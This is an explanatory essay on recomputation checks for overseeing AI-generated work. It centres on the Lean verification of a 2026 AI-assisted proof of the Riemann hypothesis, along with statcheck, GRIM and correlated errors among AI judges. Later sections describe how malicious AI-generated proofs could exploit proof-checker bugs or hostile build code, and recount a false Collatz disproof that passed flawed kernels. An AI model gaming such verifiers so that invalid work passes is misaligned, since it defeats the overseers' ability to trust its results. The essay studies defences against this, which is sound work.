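# Reproducibility checks as an oversight tool for AI-generated reasoning

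## What it means to check reasoning by recomputing it

A recomputation check repeats some or all of the steps behind a claim, using means the claimant does not control, and compares the results. Auditors do this with accounts, and scientists do it with one another's analyses. People now use the same method to help decide whether to rely on an AI system's work, such as a proof, a program, a research paper or a long piece of written reasoning.

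Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2022 definition of it as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" at the skills a task needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues' own worry is the volume, which they expect to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

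So the work may be too long for the overseer to read, too hard to judge, or both. Even when the overseer can read and judge it, reviewing the finished product is a weak safeguard, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect. Someone who cannot follow an argument as a whole may still be able to test its steps, or have a machine test them. This is useful because, as the essay *Automation and Validation* observes, an AI that is right nine times in ten could be very valuable, provided someone can identify its wrong answers.

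### Reproducible, replicable, correct

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and method, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study that collects its own data. A second analyst can test a commuter survey's reproducibility by running the original questionnaires through the original spreadsheet, but has to question new commuters to test its replicability. The National Academies found that some disciplines use the two terms in the opposite senses.

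Published papers often lack available data, and their results often fail to reproduce precisely. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Only 144 had data available. Of the 143 papers the team could test, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Replication is a harder test because it uses new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which covers the same research programme, reports a replication rate of 49% across 164 papers.

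Neither property means a result is correct. The National Academies point out that if nobody notices an error in the code, running the code again may return the same wrong number. The best-known example is Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper "Growth in a Time of Debt", which reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not get that figure from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, but they came very close to the published results once they obtained the working spreadsheet.

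A check that only compared the recomputed result with the published one would have passed the paper. But the spreadsheet also showed the individual steps, in which Herndon and colleagues found a coding error, missing data and a weighting method they considered inappropriate. Their corrected average growth rate was 2.2%. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the coding error, which according to their critics had dropped the first five countries alphabetically from the averages. They did not retract everything in dispute, and rerunning a spreadsheet cannot settle how much weight each country should get.

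### Four ways to check

The simplest way to recompute reasoning is to run the same steps again, as a diner does when adding up a restaurant bill a second time. This catches mistakes in carrying out the steps. It misses errors in the inputs, such as a dish that nobody ordered, because they go into the sum both times. It also takes about as much work as the original, which is a serious burden when the original took a month of computing.

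Another way is to verify a certificate, which is extra data that comes with an answer and lets someone check it quickly without knowing how it was found. Suppose a wedding planner must seat twenty guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. Finding an arrangement may take trial and error, but anyone can check a finished plan by going down the list of quarrels and seeing that each pair sits apart. If no arrangement exists, the planner can prove it by naming a ring of an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next and the last with the first. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables alternate around it, and with an odd number the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, despite their quarrel.

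McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues build an approach to software on this idea in *Certifying Algorithms*. With every output, the program must supply an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that output. Mehlhorn's lecture slides of the same title use the seating puzzle, in its mathematical form, as a first example. The slides also show why users might want such proofs. When asked for the smallest number x that equals both 1 and 2, a mathematics program answered 2, and when asked for the largest, it answered infinity. No such number exists, but neither reply gave the user any sign of the error.

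A formal proof needs a different kind of check, which tests whether the rules allow each step. The checker doesn't need to understand why the author took that step, just as a chess arbiter can look for illegal moves in the record of a game without understanding why the players made their moves. In mathematics, authors can use a proof assistant such as Lean to do this. They write the proof in a language so strict that a small core of the software, the kernel, can accept or reject each inference.

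Finally, a checker can derive the answer again by a different method, as a shopkeeper does when comparing the cash in the till with the day's receipts. Agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right, because the two methods share few mistakes. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the original or the check may be wrong, or neither. In the research programme that the Center for Open Science describes, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, but 74% reached the same conclusion.

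All four ways of checking depend on something the checker takes on trust. The arbiter needs the right rulebook, and the wedding guest needs a complete list of quarrels. A check's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its verdict to mean anything. A good check has a small trusted base that people have examined for reasons unrelated to the claim.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, because the checker doesn't have to search. For example, someone who looks for two smaller factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. Each extra digit in the number to be factored roughly triples how many candidates this search may have to try, but makes the multiplication only slightly longer. For many questions, though,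 nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would confirm the answer, so the checker has to repeat the work.

Computer scientists have developed a partial remedy for the difficulty of rechecking long calculations. Proofs of correct computation let a customer who has sent a calculation to someone else's machine confirm the result without running it again. Formal proofs are easy to check but used to be extremely tedious to write. *Automation and Validation* points out that this objection weakens once an AI can write the formal proof along with the result.

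### Recomputing published statistics: statcheck and GRIM

The habit of rerunning other people's analyses goes back to the early 1990s, when the geophysicist Jon Claerbout called on researchers who process seismic recordings to share their data and code. The argument, as the National Academies recount it, was that small mistakes in code can lead to serious errors in the reported results. Many authors shared neither, so later researchers looked for checks that need only the printed article. Two of these checks show what recomputation can do with so little information.

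The program statcheck checks p-values by recalculating them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention psychologists treat values up to 0.05 as significant. A p-value can be calculated from two other numbers that articles normally print, the test statistic and its degrees of freedom. According to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), statcheck converts the article to plain text, finds the statistical results, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. For example, an article might print a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. Recalculation gives 0.055, which looks like an error, but 2.0 may stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and 2.05 gives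 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 results. Half of the articles with such results contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In one article in eight, the mismatch was large enough to change whether a result was significant. A mismatch does not show which number is wrong. The program detected 67.5% of the results that a manual search found in 49 articles, and missed most of the rest because they were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. It also raises false alarms because it does not recognise p-values correctly adjusted for multiple tests.

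GRIM needs even less, only a mean and the number of people it was calculated from. Brown and Heathers (2016) explain it in *The GRIM test* with a made-up study in which 28 people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The study reports a mean of 5.19. Every rating is a whole number, so the total must be one too. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers from 28 people can average 5.19.

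Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. At least one mean was impossible in 36 of these. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed a reporting error in each.

The rate of false acceptances, in which a checker passes a wrong claim, depends on the sample size. With 28 participants, about 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with a random typing error has roughly a 28% chance of passing. With 75 participants the chance is 75%, although Brown and Heathers note that six such errors in one article would all go undetected only 17.8% of the time. From 100 participants upward, practically every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test no longer detects errors.

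The trusted base matters here too. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on the smell of sexual arousal, in which a critic had judged several reported means impossible. The critic had assumed one whole-number rating per participant, but the researchers had averaged two or three ratings for each odour. With the right denominator, some of those means were possible.

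Both tools test whether the numbers in an article fit together. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that the tools don't test provenance, the record of which run, data and code produced a number. For example, an invented test statistic passes statcheck if its p-value is calculated correctly.

### What a second checker adds

A check can be useful even if it sometimes passes wrong claims. Suppose that 20% of claims are wrong, and that a checker passes 98% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 784 of the 800 right ones and 10 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 1.3% of the 794 claims it accepts are wrong.

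In general, if a share *w* of claims is wrong, and wrong claims pass with probability *b* and right ones with probability *r*, then the share of accepted claims that are wrong is *wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)*r*). This share depends on how often the claimant is wrong as well as on the checker. If half of the claims were wrong instead of a fifth, 4.9% of the claims the same checker accepted would be wrong.

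Now add a second checker, just as good, and accept only what both pass. If the two err independently, a wrong claim gets past both with a probability of 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. Half a wrong claim per 1,000 survives, and the error rate among accepted claims falls to about 0.07%. If the second checker has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it passes the same 10 wrong claims and changes nothing. Real pairs lie in between, and even a modest correlation is expensive:

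| Invented example, 1,000 claims | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One checker | 784 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 768 | 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Two checkers, errors correlated at 0.3 | 773 | 3.4 | 0.43% |
| Two checkers, identical errors | 784 | 10 | 1.3% |

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some had proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and taking a vote on the outputs, on the assumption that the teams' mistakes would be independent. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, yet Brilliant,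 Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models have the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

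Under a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *c* carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent judges. At a correlation of about 0.2, ten judges provide about three and a half effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a similar value for a bank of ten AI judges, whose unanimous verdict was worth 3.51 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) drew its panel from seven families of models, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member on any dataset.

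Mixing models seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The experiment was small, and even the mixed pair missed 43.3% of the errors.

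These figures concern models that answer questions or read and judge. They provide little evidence about a calculator or a proof kernel, whose faults have no obvious reason to coincide with those of a language model. The main advantage of recomputation over a second opinion is that it can use a checker that works differently. This advantage shrinks if the same AI wrote the checking program or chose what the program should test.

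### Spot checks

When even a simple check would take too many resources to apply to every step, the overseer can apply it to a sample. In a hypothetical argument with 1,000 steps, one of them bad, a sample of 50 random steps has a 5% chance of including the bad one. To raise that chance to 95%, the checker would have to test 950 steps, which is almost as much work as testing all of them.

The chance of finding an error rises quickly as errors become more common. With ten bad steps among the 1,000, a sample of 50 finds at least one about 40% of the time; with a hundred, more than 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a careless or habitually dishonest worker, but bad at finding a single error that invalidates a proof. A 5% chance of finding that error is too low for a chain of reasoning, where every later step may depend on an earlier one. Sampling better suits the audits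 that Bodkin and colleagues propose, which would pick out individual pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, to detect systematic failures of understanding with modest resources.

### Three questions for any check

The value of a passed check depends on what the checker recomputed, what it relied on (its trusted base), and what could still be wrong. Statcheck recomputes one p-value from two printed numbers. Its trusted base includes the conversion to plain text, the assumption that a test is two-sided unless the article indicates otherwise, and the statistical functions, which Nuijten and colleagues compared with those in Excel and found to agree to the tenth decimal place. Nearly everything else about the study could still be wrong after the check passes. For example, the data could be fabricated or the test could be poorly chosen.

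Formal verification is a far more powerful check, but it can leave just as much unverified. *Automation and Validation* gives the example of formally verified collision-avoidance software for aircraft. The guarantee held only for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and hardly anyone would need the software under those conditions. According to the essay, a proof assistant could have a bug, but it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing.

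## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. It states that every number at which this function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given size and the number that theory predicts. Thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis.

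On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of months of work with Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files, but no readable paper. Volunteers who unpacked the files counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish the prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months.

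Alpöge openly acknowledged not having mastered large parts of the argument. Nobody could vouch for the proof from having followed it, so trust in it depended on whether machines could retrace its steps, which they did quickly. On 21 November the developers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The release had come a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Maier reports that Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation of the timing, though the certification did not depend on anyone's motives.

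### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Lean performs this check with type theory, which assigns a type to every expression. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of that statement as an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

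Suppose that P stands for "it is raining" and Q for "the street is wet". A very small theorem says that if rain makes the street wet, and it is raining, then the street is wet. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

`(P → Q) → P → Q`

The arrow means "implies", but it also describes a function, because a proof of P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of the whole theorem therefore needs two inputs. One is f, a proof that rain makes the street wet, and the other is p, a proof that it is raining. Applying f to p gives a proof that the street is wet, so the complete proof is this term:

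`fun (f : P → Q) (p : P) => f p`

The kernel has no idea what rain is. It goes through the term with fixed rules:

1. The term declares that f has type P → Q and that p has type P. The kernel records both.
2. It reaches `f p`. A function of type P → Q needs an input of type P, and p has that type, so `f p` has type Q.
3. A function that takes p and returns something of type Q has type P → Q.
4. A function that takes f and returns something of type P → Q has type (P → Q) → P → Q.
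5. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They are identical, so it accepts the proof.

Now suppose someone tries to prove the reverse, that if rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, then it is raining. Applying f to a proof q that the street is wet fails at step 2, and the kernel rejects the term, because f takes a proof of rain. The rejection is correct, since a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the street.

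Authors usually build such terms with Lean commands called tactics instead of writing them by hand. An exercise in the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* has students prove this theorem with four tactics. A tactic can contain a bug, and an AI can pick a tactic for a bad reason or no reason. Neither affects the check, because the kernel examines only the finished term.

The main theorems in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depend on almost 1.5 million declarations, which are named definitions, theorems and axioms. The kernel checks each one using only its own rules and the declarations it has already accepted.

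### Axioms and exported proofs

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. One of them allows a proof to pick an object from any collection known not to be empty. But authors can also declare their own axioms, so they could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in two lines by declaring it as an axiom and then citing it. The kernel would accept this proof because the term has the right type. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, works in much the same way.

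A checker can expose both tricks by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did this on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof's main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

A harder problem is that building a Lean proof runs its tactics and any other code the author has included. This code can do whatever an ordinary program can. It could delete files, or alter Lean so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof "malicious" if it may try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category, whether or not anyone suspects the AI of bad intent.

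The remedy is to separate building from checking. A computer builds the proof in a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the machine, then writes every declaration, with its full term, to a data file called an export. The kernel reads and checks this file outside the sandbox. Nothing in the file runs, so hostile code in the source can't interfere with the check.

An export is also a certificate, so whoever checks it does not have to trust the computer that produced it. If something went wrong during the build, the export either contains an invalid step, which a sound kernel rejects, or still contains a valid proof. The export of Alpöge's proof is 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland put it online for anyone to check.

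### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a procedure for judging AI-generated Lean proofs. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), was a response to hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many with Lean code. It sets out four questions to answer before saying that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certification around these questions.

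Buzzard starts with the formal statement, because a kernel cannot check whether it is the statement mathematicians intend. This was unusually easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because the theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts in Lean and number theory. Neither Alpöge nor Claude controlled the wording. Proof assistants could express the hypothesis long before anyone could prove it. Buzzard (2021) mentioned this while doubting that a computer would find a proof by itself within ten years.

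Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that, for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, *s* does not equal −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(*n* + 1) gives exactly the exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary one.

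Four other theorems in the release state the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7, just as they use the zeta function to study the primes as a whole. Maier points out that the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often refers to broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

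Other famous problems are much harder to state. When Buzzard wrote, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. An AI company had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which relied on about 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. For theorems like these, people have to read many lines of definitions before the kernel's check is useful.

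The code compiles in Lean without errors. Sutherland's build of all 175,187 files finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the following afternoon, dozens of people had built the code and obtained the same export. Maier adds that a sandboxed build without network access also produced this export.

Buzzard then asks whether the code proves the right statement. Checking the wording isn't enough, because an author could use the familiar words and quietly change what they mean. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib, states the theorems and leaves the proofs blank. Two independent tools, `comparator` and a mode of the checker con-leche, then compared the challenge with the export, including the definitions each statement depends on. Both showed that Alpöge's code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib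 files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The last question is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the kernel. The kernel had already accepted every step during the build, but untrusted code was running alongside it. The checkers therefore replayed the proof by running the stored terms from each compiled file through the kernel again. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, both ran this replay. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files).

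A replay through the same kernel would repeat any mistake in that kernel, so both mathematicians also used nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. In Rubinstein's run, nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. In Sutherland's run, Mario Carneiro's kernel lean4lean also accepted all the modules, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. Volunteers added more checkers written in other programming languages.

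These extra kernels mattered more than usual for this proof. According to Maier, some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's ordinary preliminary checks, so the kernel was the only safeguard.

No check rejected the proof, but the versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean could not process it because they did not support one of its definitions. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole export the same evening. Accounts differ on how much of the checking had finished when the communities issued their certificate. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier reports that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, although the official kernel had by then accepted every module in the replay.

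### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

Running several kernels helps only if they do not share a mistake. This was a real concern because in July 2026 a bug had let Lean's official kernel accept an invalid proof, as *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this without being told to, but concluded that Lean needed checkers that were themselves proved correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains how con-leche came about.

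Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean, and it comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. The formal proof translates Lean into set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and the formal proof shows that every term con-leche accepts becomes a member of its type's set. A contradiction, which has no proofs, becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would have to become a member of the empty set, which has no members.

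This rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure. It also answers the doubt that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction that a proof could exploit. The extra assurance does not make checking slower. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

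Some trust remains necessary. The argument relies on the consistency of set theory, as nearly all of mathematics does. It is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A flaw in con-leche's procedure could survive only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted that proof.

Finally, the software that turns con-leche into a runnable program could have a bug. Con-ron addresses this possibility. It is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a machine-checked proof that it follows the same procedure. The two programs run on different underlying software, so the same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

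Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the AI that helped to find the proof also helped to check it. The verdicts came from programs that behave the same way whoever starts them, including Bailey's nanoda, which makes this overlap a much less serious weakness than if the check had consisted of asking Claude for its opinion. Sutherland published the export, digital fingerprints of the files and the commands to repeat the checks, so a sceptic can run them without using Claude.

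### A shorter proof, and the cost of checking

Volunteers tried to shrink the original proof as soon as it appeared. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a project that deleted everything the final theorems did not use. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the reduced version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had added to Lean's library.

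On 25 November Luke Sernau released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Because the theorem statements were identical and the same tests applied, nobody had to work out how the new argument related to the old one.

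Rubinstein checked the compact edition and published the result the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and the theorems again depended only on the three standard axioms. The comparison tool confirmed the statements and ran six kernels, including Lean's official one. All six accepted the proof, taking five hours in total. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with it gave the same result. The official kernel's acceptance of the shorter proof made up for the runs unfinished on 22 November, because the shorter proof establishes the same theorems.

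The figures below come from different machines, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Task | Machine | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the original proof | High-end cloud machine | 21 hours | Jay |
| Check its export with nanoda | 80 threads | 28 minutes | Sutherland |
| Check its export with con-leche | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | Under 4 minutes | Sutherland |
| Build the compact proof, with Mathlib already built | 12 cores, 24 GB of memory | 1–2 hours | Jay |
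| Compare statements and run six kernels on the compact proof | University computers | 5 hours | Rubinstein |

Most of the effort goes into building the terms. Once they exist, a fast kernel can check them in minutes, so a published export helps people who do not have access to a large computer for a day. Sutherland estimates that the standard comparison on the original export takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have.

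Buzzard had run into this obstacle with an earlier proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and the new work translated a known proof into 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, but Buzzard's machine quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told the company that it was impossible to say anything about the proof without seeing it compile. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

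The drawback of that solution is that the claimant supplied the computer, whereas a recomputation check is supposed to use means the claimant does not control. There is no sign that this affected the result. But the more computing a check requires, the fewer outsiders can run it on their own equipment. The Riemann proof attracted dozens of volunteers, but a proof of the same length for a less famous theorem might attract none.

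Formal proofs are also getting longer, and AI can write them much faster than people can. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. De Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that the current method of checking with outside kernels does not scale to these sizes. One improvement would be incremental checking, so that a small change to a library would not require rechecking all of it.

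### A proof that nobody can explain

This work established that the Riemann hypothesis is true without explaining why. Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, had made a related point about OpenAI's results in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" until a mathematician has studied the proof and found it convincing.

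Others immediately began trying to extract an explanation from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (RH atlas, 2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three stages. First, results from number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Then a standard technique from analysis shows that a zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would break this limit. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the other side of the line. The difficulty lies in the first stage. To test parts of this explanation, the atlas also has Lean's kernel check the later stages separately, with the limit as an assumption.

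Rubinstein's more detailed guide to the proof aims to present the argument for the zeta function in the style of ordinary number theory. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. It proves none of these outright, so a reader who wants to know why they hold still has to read the Lean code. The compact proof may make the remaining work easier, since Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

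On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He ranked first a proof that the Euler equations for an idealised fluid can break down in finite time, which has both a human-readable text and a Lean version. He put second a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe friction within the fluid. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes the written Navier–Stokes proof as readable but incomplete. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

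Another event that day showed that a readable proof can be wrong. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had already spent months reading it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians could not rely on Masullo's readable proof the way they could on Alpöge's unreadable one.

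For some purposes, it is enough to know that a proof has passed the check. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), once a theorem is in a library, others can use it with full confidence even if they do not fully understand its proof. Volunteers used Alpöge's proof this way within two days of the release, combining it with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

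Someone who hopes to solve the next problem needs the ideas as well. Tao (2026) had raised this concern in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, when nobody had settled whether their solutions can break down. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so an answer would change little for them. Much of the problem's value lay in the further mathematics that solving it could inspire, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might take a form that spoiled this value.

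## A false disproof that passed, and formal code that proves something else

On 25 July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof appeared, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The proof was wrong, but it contained no `sorry` and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, the separately written kernel that mathematicians later ran on the Riemann proof.

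The Collatz conjecture is nearly a century old, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes the procedure behind it. The procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a disproof would show that some number never does.

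Kumar's code did not establish this. According to de Moura, it exploited a bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it in a new version the same day. The release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advised anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

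A proof of `False` is about the worst failure a proof assistant can have, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone has proved both that it is raining and that it is not. Since it is raining, "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is true. But it is not raining, so the moon must be made of cheese. Kumar could have used the same bug to prove the Collatz conjecture just as easily as to disprove it.

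Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, nanoda had an unrelated gap, and a single faulty expression got past both. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the disproof passed on a week-old version without the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

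A third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped. It had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's method for that kind of definition. The July bug also worked against `comparator`, a tool that separates building from checking and that The Lean Language Reference recommends for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

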